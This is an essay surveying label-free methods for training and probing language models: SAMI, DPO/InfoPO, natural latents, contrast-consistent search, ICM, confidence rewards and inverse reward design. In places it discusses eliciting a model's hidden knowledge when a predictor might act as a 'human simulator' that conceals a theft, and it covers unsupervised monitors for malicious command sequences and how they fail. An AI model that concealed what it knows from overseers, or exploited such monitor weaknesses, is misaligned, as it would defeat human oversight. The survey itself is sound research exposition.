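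The model needs an initial connection between constitutions and behaviour because the loss would be the same if that connection were reversed. Suppose the original model gave instructions when told to obey the law and suggested a locksmith when told to disregard it. The replies in the table would swap places, but each would still have a share of 3/4 under the constitution that produced it. The loss would still be 0.415 bits, and training would strengthen the reversed behaviour. Pretraining provides the correct connection because instructions in the training data usually come before text that obeys them.

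A reply can also identify its constitution without following it. A model could answer every query identically except for beginning with "One" under the first constitution and "Two" under the second. Replies would then be easy to match to their constitutions, and the loss would be close to zero. A model that starts from ordinary text is unlikely to develop such a code in a few updates, but milder versions do appear. One trained model refused to give out an actor's email address because this was "not within the scope of my constitution". When asked for a pumpkin pie recipe, the model promised a "detailed and insightful" one, repeating the constitution's wording, but the recipe had the same number of steps as the original model's. Such phrases make it easier to tell which constitution the model received, whether or not they improve the answer.

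SAMI does more than teach phrases. Asked how to pick a lock, the original model began to list the tools, while the trained model recommended a locksmith. In another experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to summarise posts according to 15 principles, such as using emojis or precise technical language, then tested it on five new ones. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries 63 per cent of the time on the new principles, and 67 per cent when the model reasoned before answering. An arbitrary code for the first 15 principles would not have carried over to the new ones. Repeating a principle's wording would carry over, though, and could impress a judge who had just read the principle. Researchers could measure how much this matters by removing stock phrases from the replies before a judge compares their contents.

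The loss treats principles and their opposites equally, so SAMI also trains the model to disregard the law when its constitution includes that principle. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help train models to follow harmful principles. The designer's preference between constitutions takes effect only when someone chooses which one to put in the prompt. The researchers also imposed some preferences by hand. In the dialogue experiment, they removed replies that began "I'm sorry" so that the model would not learn to be evasive.

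### Adding a record of preferences

InfoPO, a method by Xiao and colleagues, uses human preferences as the relevance variable. It trains on pairs of replies in which a person or another judge has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. The method uses the mutual information between a reply and its mark, given the prompt.

Xiao and colleagues first show that a popular method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, already fits this description. Let y⁺ be the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one, and let r(y) be the probability of a reply under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. DPO's loss is

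−log [r(y⁺)^β / (r(y⁺)^β + r(y⁻)^β)]

This is InfoNCE with two candidates and with r(y)^β as the measure of fit. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between the replies, the chosen reply can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. For example, the loss improves if the chosen reply's probability halves and the rejected reply's falls to a hundredth. Xiao and colleagues think this harms reasoning. Their replacement, based on the NWJ bound, rewards the chosen reply's probability directly:

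−log π(y⁺|x) + r(y⁻)

On AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, InfoPO had a win rate of 26.6 per cent with Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.5 for DPO and 20.3 for the next-best method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 49.1 per cent against DPO's 38.7. With Mistral-7B, however, two older methods beat it on GSM8K.

Mutual information explains less of this than the name suggests. Swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" throughout the data would not change the mutual information, but it would train the model to write the replies that people disliked. The model learns to write the preferred replies because the loss makes replies labelled "chosen" more probable. The true mutual information between replies and labels in a fixed dataset also stays the same throughout training. InfoPO therefore gets the designer's intention from people's judgements, while SAMI gets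 it from a written text and the model's existing tendency to follow such texts. Methods that look for labels that predict one another try to use neither source.

### Variables that any agent would find

Naming Y would be unnecessary if some summaries of the world were good ones for any agent, whoever designed it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that such summaries would meet. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, like the bias of a coin. They call a latent Λ natural for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

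- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. Measuring either of two separate portions of gas in equilibrium reveals the temperature of both. Given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide almost no further information about those in the other.

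In the main theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, his latent must determine anything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent if X₁ and X₂ each determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two differ only by a relabelling.

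Real cases often meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and she considers every bias equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's majority result is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that majority. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up 6 per cent of the cases.

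Some variables have no natural latent. For example, the plant's state and an alarm that matches it 90 per cent of the time have none, because no variable both explains their connection and can be determined with certainty from either one alone. The state satisfies mediation, but the alarm does not fully determine it. Now suppose the plant has 100 such alarms that err independently, split into two groups of 50. Either group almost always reveals the state, and the groups are independent given the state, so the state is nearly a natural latent. An engineer could find it without being told that danger matters, but could not tell which of its two values means danger.

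Wentworth and Lorell's conditions still leave the designer a choice. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the division can determine what counts as relevant. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same animal on different days, they have the animal in common, so the animal is the natural latent. If they instead show different animals at the same place and time, the natural latent is the weather. A designer who once chose between animal and weather labels would now choose how to pair the photographs. Some divisions, such as separate places or times, may already exist in the world, and these could be easier to agree on than a list of labels.

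The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. It does not limit how long the translation takes to write down or compute, and those demands made the direct translator so hard to obtain in Christiano and colleagues' vault example. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents.

Wentworth and Lorell's evidence that different minds find the same latents is indirect. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and infer that babies must already have picked out most of the possible meanings. They also cite Huh and colleagues' finding that different networks develop similar representations. However, the fine-grained agreement between vision and language models largely disappeared in Koepke and colleagues' larger collection. Wentworth and Lorell's paper includes the coin calculation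 but no experiment on trained networks. A direct test would train two networks on the same data, find a variable in one that meets both conditions, and check whether it can be computed from the other.

The redundancy condition also excludes some of the facts that designers most want a system to report. If a thief steals the diamond from the vault and leaves a perfect picture of it in front of the camera, a good predictor may be able to infer the theft from the plan of action, but not from the video. So the theft is not a natural latent for the plan and the video, and the theorem does not guarantee that the predictor's concept of it will translate into ours.

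## Replacing labels with consistency and mutual predictability

People watching the vault's camera cannot tell a perfect fake image of the diamond from a real one, so their labels cannot teach a system about such cases. But a language model may already have formed a concept of truth while learning to predict text. Designers would then only need to find that concept, perhaps by using properties that truth must have, such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. An objective built on such properties could refer only to probabilities and still pick out something meaningful, because the model would already contain the meaning.

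### Searching for a direction that behaves like truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. The method pairs each yes-or-no question with both possible answers. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, x⁺ and x⁻. The researchers ran a model on both texts and recorded its activations. To remove the effect of the different last words, they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

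They then trained a linear probe to turn each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. The loss for each question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy this, so the right-hand term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Neither term uses a label or anything the model writes.

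Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to balance the two options, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. CCS therefore seemed to detect something other than what the model was about to write.

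The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". If p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) add up to 1, replacing every p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged, just as rewiring the plant's alarm left its mutual information unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported the higher of the two possible accuracies, but choosing the higher one requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the "true" end, since "A and B" is false whenever A is false. But swapping true and false makes "and" behave like "or", so this works only for someone who already knows which word means "and" and which means "or".

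### Other features that satisfy the same loss

CCS depends on few other features of a model being as consistent as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself does nothing to exclude them. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for whether the question mentions an animal.

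| Question | Truth: p("Yes"), p("No") | Animal: p("Yes"), p("No") |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Total loss | 0 | 0 |

They also proved that for any probe, however imperfect, and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, some other probe sorts them that way with exactly the same loss. This proof uses a slightly corrected loss that treats the two answers symmetrically. Neither theorem shows that training would find such probes, or that a linear probe could express them. In practice, the result depends on which features are salient, or prominently represented in the model.

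Farquhar and colleagues therefore deliberately added salient features. They ended each of a set of film reviews with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, and applied CCS and two standard clustering methods to the activations of Chinchilla. All three methods dropped to chance accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The clustering methods and many of the CCS probes instead separated the reviews by the added word, with 100 per cent accuracy.

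A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have represented an opinion at all, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. Another experiment avoided this problem by showing Alice classifying texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, which she had not yet classified, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. The clustering methods mostly gave the correct topic.

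CCS also agreed with one of the clustering methods more often than their accuracies alone would explain, even though that method does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency term contributes little, and that CCS works when truth happens to be salient.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements won't solve the problem. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and these beliefs can be consistent too. Their argument is convincing for any method that relies on logic alone, because a coherent set of false beliefs can pass every logical test that the truth passes, as would the human simulator from the vault example.

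### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a requirement that depends on what the model has learned. Their method, internal coherence maximisation or ICM, searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another. For a dataset D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels)

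The model computes each label's probability with the other labelled examples in its prompt. Labels that follow one concept familiar to the model should score well, because the other examples show which concept is in use.

Giving every item the same label can score even better. Suppose there are 100 claims. If all the labels are "True", the model might give each one a probability of 0.99, for a total of −1.0 in natural logarithms. Correct labels are harder to guess, and at 0.9 each they would total −10.5. Wen and colleagues therefore add a logical constraint. In a comparison task, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

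U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

where I(D) counts the contradictions and α sets how much predictability matters. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably one with a logical link to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model makes most probable.
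3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the conflicting pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the temperature T declines as the search goes on.

The search can revisit examples to correct early mistakes. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

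Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking its tests, and the reverse of each. The constraint allows four sets of labels. In two of them, honesty and correct code get the same label, either harmless or harmful. CCS would not favor either of these two sets. ICM favors the one that labels both harmless, because the pretrained model has learned from text how people use "true" and "harmless" and assigns more probability to calling honesty harmless.

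The method is closely related to compression, as Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of labels as the logarithm of the labels' joint probability, so negative coherence is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the model. If the first label takes 1 bit and the model gives each of the next 99 a probability of 0.9, the whole set takes about 16 bits. Random labels would take about 100. ICM's score differs slightly because the model predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones.

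Qiu and colleagues prove that maximising coherence amounts to penalising description length, with the pretrained model in place of a programming language. For a learner that also has some true labels, they show that the best guarantee of accuracy comes from the prior closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution that produces the correct labels. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available in practice. The arbitrary choice of language in Kolmogorov complexity then becomes a choice of training text. This is an improvement, but the guarantee depends on how well what people have written matches the labels the designers want.

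### How well it worked

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models trained only to predict the next token. The figures are percentages of correct answers on new examples.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is this solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's judgement of each pair) |
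| Blog posts: which of these did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 (true labels) |

The blog-post task comes closest to what designers ultimately want, because people are bad at it. Wen and colleagues' annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time and ICM about 80 per cent, so the method brought out an ability the model could not have learned from human labels.

A faster version of ICM also produced labels for training a chat assistant. With this method, the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 comparisons of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Two assistants were trained by reinforcement learning, one using a reward model trained on these labels and the other using a reward model trained on human labels. A production reward model scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety,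 and worse on mathematics and code. However, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate than the one trained without them, mainly because of two difficult test sets.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes these results look less surprising. It tests how far simpler methods can close the performance gap between asking a model directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Showing the model examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap, presumably because the examples make the task clear even when their labels are wrong. Feeding the model's own answers back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 per cent. These procedures do not compute mutual predictability, although they may raise it indirectly.

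Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, true labels raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points, while their own label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The main finding still holds, since their simple procedures nearly matched true labels on the smaller datasets. But it is doubtful that mutual predictability explains this result, which probably reflects how little new knowledge a small set of true labels adds.

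### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one test to make ICM fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one mentions the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The intended labels met the formula's criteria because they never contradicted one another and a model that had seen enough of them could probably have predicted the rest. But the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun, and nothing in the procedure conveyed this person's taste to it.

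The failure makes it easier to see what people contributed to the successes, which included writing the question. In the LessWrong announcement of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs something like a human description of the task. A commenter who had replicated the work attributed much of its success to consistency and to words such as "truthfulness" in the prompts. When the commenter applied the method to a set of moral dilemmas, the labels came to separate restraint and self-care from assertive, duty-bound risk-taking. This is a sensible way to sort dilemmas, but it does not identify the right choice. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applies ICM to moral judgements because true labels are so hard to agree on there. That also makes it hard to check whether the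 method has found the intended distinction.

People also supplied the constraint. Without it, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every item the same label. On TruthfulQA, the constraint also revealed some information about the true labels. Wen and colleagues describe it as a rule that two different answers cannot both be true, but Shrivastava and colleagues found that it had been computed from the true labels. For example, one question is about the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the candidate answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four had the same true label, so under the constraint the search had to label them all true or all false. A model that could rule out only Rome, because it is a capital, could then get the other three right. The score of 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA is therefore weaker evidence than the results on the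 other tasks.

The largest human contribution is the pretraining text, in which people had already used "harmless", "correct" and "true" many times. To test how much the model's own concepts matter, Wen and colleagues made labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Models that learned from these labels did worse. The researchers think this is because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM brings out the model's concept, and people still have to check whether it is the one they had in mind.

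### When truth is not the most salient feature

The benchmarks in these studies are unusually favourable. They contain about as many true items as false ones, every item has a definite answer, and nothing in them is more salient than correctness. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removes these advantages one at a time. It tests CCS and a clustering method, as well as feeding a model's answers back to it as examples, a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. It also tests probes trained on labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers.

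Another experiment made a different feature salient. It gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss therefore seems to depend on how salient the feature is to the model, and an expert's opinion is useful for predicting human text.

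Naming the intended concept in the prompt did not solve the problem. One dataset contained political statements with separate labels for whether they were factually correct and whether they were left-wing. Every method's answers matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones when the prompt asked about politics, and nearly all still did when it asked about factual correctness. In a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity about as well as, or better than, sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

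Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS did as well as usual or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, which surprised the researchers, but it did much worse when every solution was right. They also tested sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran malware. This resembles real monitoring, where almost everything a monitor sees is safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

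To test how methods handle questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on the right to bear arms. A good method would give the maths solutions very high or very low truth scores and the opinions intermediate ones. They measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the maths, which would be 50 per cent if both kinds of item had the same distribution of scores and close to 100 per cent for an ideal method. No method without labels for these items reached 60 per cent, although some judged the maths well. CCS learned to tell maths from politics. Feeding back the model's answers led it to classify all the politically liberal opinions as correct, according to the team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

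They tried combining up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the intended concept, and adding labels from the easy task, in the hope of excluding the wrong concepts. Each remedy helped in some cases, but neither worked reliably. For instance, combining probes from the clustering method avoided tracking political leaning instead of truth in the dataset of factual claims, but it did not help with the online comments. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the whole model, and its mixture of maths and politics is artificial. Still, its warning that these methods can fail unnoticed is well founded, because people would use them where they have no true labels and so could not tell a probe for political leaning from a probe for truth.

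### Rewarding confidence

A simpler objective rewards confident predictions and requires no search for labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more probable. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead rewards low entropy in the model's next-token predictions, and reports better reasoning without using any correct answers in training. Other versions reward agreement with the most common answer among several attempts.

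He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what such rewards do. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If training fully optimised the reward for agreement, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose that e^(1/β) is 3. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.60 then goes to 0.82, 0.93 and 0.98 in successive rounds. The formula gives the same numbers whether the answer is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way to the formula's result in each round. But He and colleagues prove that, if the most common answer stays the same and keeps gaining probability, the model ends up giving only that answer, which they call sharpening.

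Sharpening helps when the most common answer is usually right. In their main experiment, a small Qwen model that learned from its own majority votes initially kept pace with one that learned from correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward continued to rise. They varied the settings of five such rewards and found that nearly all eventually declined. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

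Some of the rewards also had unintended optima. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made the model's answers too brief, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Rewarding low average entropy favours repetition, because a phrase that has just occurred several times is easy to predict. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) similarly warns that, in creative writing, rewards for confidence push models towards common, formulaic text.

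Training on single mathematics problems showed the mechanism more directly. On 22 of 25 problems, the model became more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong, and its preference changed on only 3. Surprisingly, training on any one of six problems where the model's preferred answers were mostly wrong still led it to solve two problems it had not trained on. A model can be confidently wrong on one problem and still favour the right answer on others, which may be why He and colleagues found these rewards safer on small datasets.

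*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested whether wrong majority votes cause the collapse. Training on all the votes raised performance and then ruined it, while leaving out the wrong votes kept it stable. This is good evidence about the cause, but it isn't a remedy, because the researchers needed the correct answers to know which votes to leave out. He and colleagues are more hopeful about outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but someone still has to state the theorem they want proved.

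### When lower entropy means a better answer

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy is informative when the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) examines when confidence correlates with correctness as a model reasons through a problem.

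They point out that becoming more certain does not imply becoming more correct. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, and a line of reasoning shifts these to 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits while the right answer becomes less likely. Their assumption is that, among the steps that lower the entropy of the answer, the log-probability of the right answer rises on average:

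E[log p(right answer after the step) − log p(right answer before it) | entropy fell] > 0

Next-token training alone does not ensure that this assumption holds. It can teach a model that certain kinds of reasoning lead to certain answers, but the assumption holds only if the reasoning in the training data tends to lead to correct answers.

They measured the entropy of the answer and the surprisal of the correct answer at several points in each piece of reasoning, because checking every step would have taken too much computation. A positive correlation between the two means the correct answer tends to become more probable as the model becomes more certain. The table gives averages for pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions.

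| Model | School maths, pretrained | School maths, further trained | Competition maths, pretrained | Competition maths, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.30 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

On average, the pretrained Llama and Gemma models were less likely to be right as they grew more certain. Further training reversed this, and in a controlled fine-tuning experiment, supervised training also strengthened the link between certainty and correctness. So when confidence is a good guide to correctness, it is often because people have already trained the model on correct answers. The pretrained Qwen model is an exception, which may help explain the early success of confidence rewards. Wen and colleagues note that the studies that minimised entropy relied on particular Qwen models, mostly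 for maths and code.

Even a model trained for reasoning can lose the link when problems are too hard. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the correlation was 0.80 on school maths and −0.77 on competition maths. Entropy can fall in both cases, and telling them apart requires knowing the correct answers to some of the problems.

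## Building a model of the speaker into the objective

Even when people know the correct answers, the labels, instructions and rewards they give depend on how they express themselves as well as on what they want. A system could therefore treat these as evidence of what people meant, not as a definition of it. To do so, it needs an explicit model of how people speak or choose, which corresponds to the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

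### A game with three faces

Rational speech act models describe how listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) uses a game in which a speaker must pick out one of three men with a single word. The first man has only a moustache, the second has glasses and a moustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. If the speaker says "glasses", she could mean the second or the third man, but she more likely means the second, because she could have said "hat" for the third.

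The model has three steps:

- A literal listener considers only which men the word is true of: L₀(m | u) ∝ l(m, u) P(m)
- The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right man: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)])
- A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) P(m)

The man she means is m, and the word is u. The lexicon l(m, u) is 1 if the word is true of the man and 0 if not, and P(m) is the probability of each man before she speaks. C(u) is the cost of speaking and α is how much she cares about informing the listener, as with Merrill and colleagues' Gricean speakers. In the table, α is 1, costs are ignored and the men are equally likely.

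| Man | Literal listener, on hearing "glasses" | Chance that a speaker who means him says "glasses" | Pragmatic listener, on hearing "glasses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glasses and moustache | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| Hat and glasses | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/5 |

If α is 4, the pragmatic listener's probability for the second man rises from 0.6 to 0.89. One can also repeat the last two steps, so that the speaker anticipates the pragmatic listener, and so on. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared such models with people's answers in an online version of the game. The best-fitting model, with α at 0.9 and a single round, had a correlation of 0.98 with those answers, although a game with three words and three men is not a demanding test.

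### What the formula leaves to the lexicon

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that each round of this reasoning raises, or at least does not lower, a single quantity:

G = H(U | M) + α E[log L(m | u) − C(u)]

The first term is the entropy of the speaker's words given what she means. It is highest when she picks words at random, which they interpret as making little effort. They also propose a variant based on rate-distortion theory, Shannon's theory of how few bits are enough when some error is acceptable. In this variant, speaker and listener minimise

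F = I(M; U) − α E[log L(m | u) − C(u)]

so the speaker pays for the information her words carry, not for choosing them carefully. The two versions differ if the speaker can also say "friend", which is true of all three men. When α is 0.5, the best speaker under G uses all the words almost at random, while the best speaker under F always says "friend". In the original game, the variant fitted people's answers about equally well, with a correlation of 0.97.

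Apart from the cost of words, both formulas contain only probabilities and information measures, and neither contains the lexicon. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that every one-to-one code is optimal if α is above 1, there are as many words as equally likely meanings, words have no cost, and the lexicon makes some uses unlikely without forbidding any. One such code uses "hat" for the man with only a moustache. Words keep their ordinary meanings because the reasoning starts from a literal listener who knows them. A strict lexicon, which rules out false uses, also preserves these meanings. In the game, only "moustache" is true of the first man, which leaves "glasses" for the second and "hat" for the third.

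The model of the speaker matters just as much. If the speaker cannot see the hats, she always says "glasses" for the third man and says it half the time for the second. When she says "glasses", she therefore means the third man with probability 2/3. A listener who assumed that she could see the hats, and that α was 4, would be 89 per cent sure she meant the second man but would be right only a third of the time. Real speakers depart from such models in less obvious ways, such as by being redundant, which reversed the sign of Merrill and colleagues' entailment test.

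### A reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to reward functions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and writes a reward that works well there. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. If it optimizes her reward as written, it may drive straight through the lava.

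They treat the reward Alice wrote as something she said in a particular context, namely the environment she had in mind. Their model of the designer is

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in that environment, and β is how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns the stated reward into probabilities for the possible true ones.

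In a simple example, grass lies across the shortest path on Alice's map. The robot loses 1 point if it goes round the grass. If it crosses, it loses 3 points if Alice minds and none if she doesn't. She can penalise grass in the reward, so that the robot goes round, or leave grass out, so that it crosses. With β at 1, she would penalise grass with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot initially thinks both equally likely, seeing the penalty raises its probability that she minds to 0.77 and reduces its uncertainty about whether she minds from 1 bit to 0.785 bits.

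Lava is different because the map has none. A reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour on this map, so the robot learns nothing from Alice's silence about lava. If the robot began with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she minds lava, it still has 1 bit.

A robot that maximised its average estimate of the reward would behave the same however uncertain that estimate was, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards. In simulations, it avoided lava much better than a robot that took the stated reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw readings from each square. All the methods did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

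Bayes' rule and entropy work the same way whatever the robot believes about Alice. Her intention enters the calculation through the assumption that she picks rewards whose consequences she would like, and through the robot's belief about which map she had in mind. An error in that belief can be disastrous. If the robot wrongly thought that the shortest path on her map crossed lava, and that crossing it would have lost her 10 points if she minded lava, it would take her silence as strong evidence that lava is harmless and put the chance that she minds it at about 1 in 6,000.

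The method also needs a good list of candidate rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that someone must supply a prior over the possible true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method will fail if nothing on the list is close to what the designer wants, and that their model does not allow for systematic mistakes. Planning for the worst case also requires choosing what counts as zero reward, and that choice can change which action looks safest. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions.

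### Counting the answers a system needs

Information theory gives the minimum number of such questions. If 1,024 candidate goals are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A yes-or-no answer provides at most 1 bit, and it provides the full bit only when half the candidates predict "yes" and half predict "no". So the system needs at least 10 answers, and 10 are enough only if every answer is correct and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

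The system needs more answers when some of them may be wrong. An answer that is wrong 10 per cent of the time provides only 0.531 bits, like the plant's alarm, so the system needs at least 19 answers (10/0.531 = 18.8). A simple procedure, asking each of ten well-chosen questions three times and accepting the majority answer, takes 30 answers and still finds the right candidate only about 75 per cent of the time.

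The choice of questions matters even more. If only one of the 1,024 candidates predicts a different answer from the rest, a correct answer provides 0.011 bits on average. If all the candidates agree, the answer provides no information. A million labels from easy cases would therefore not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator in the vault example.

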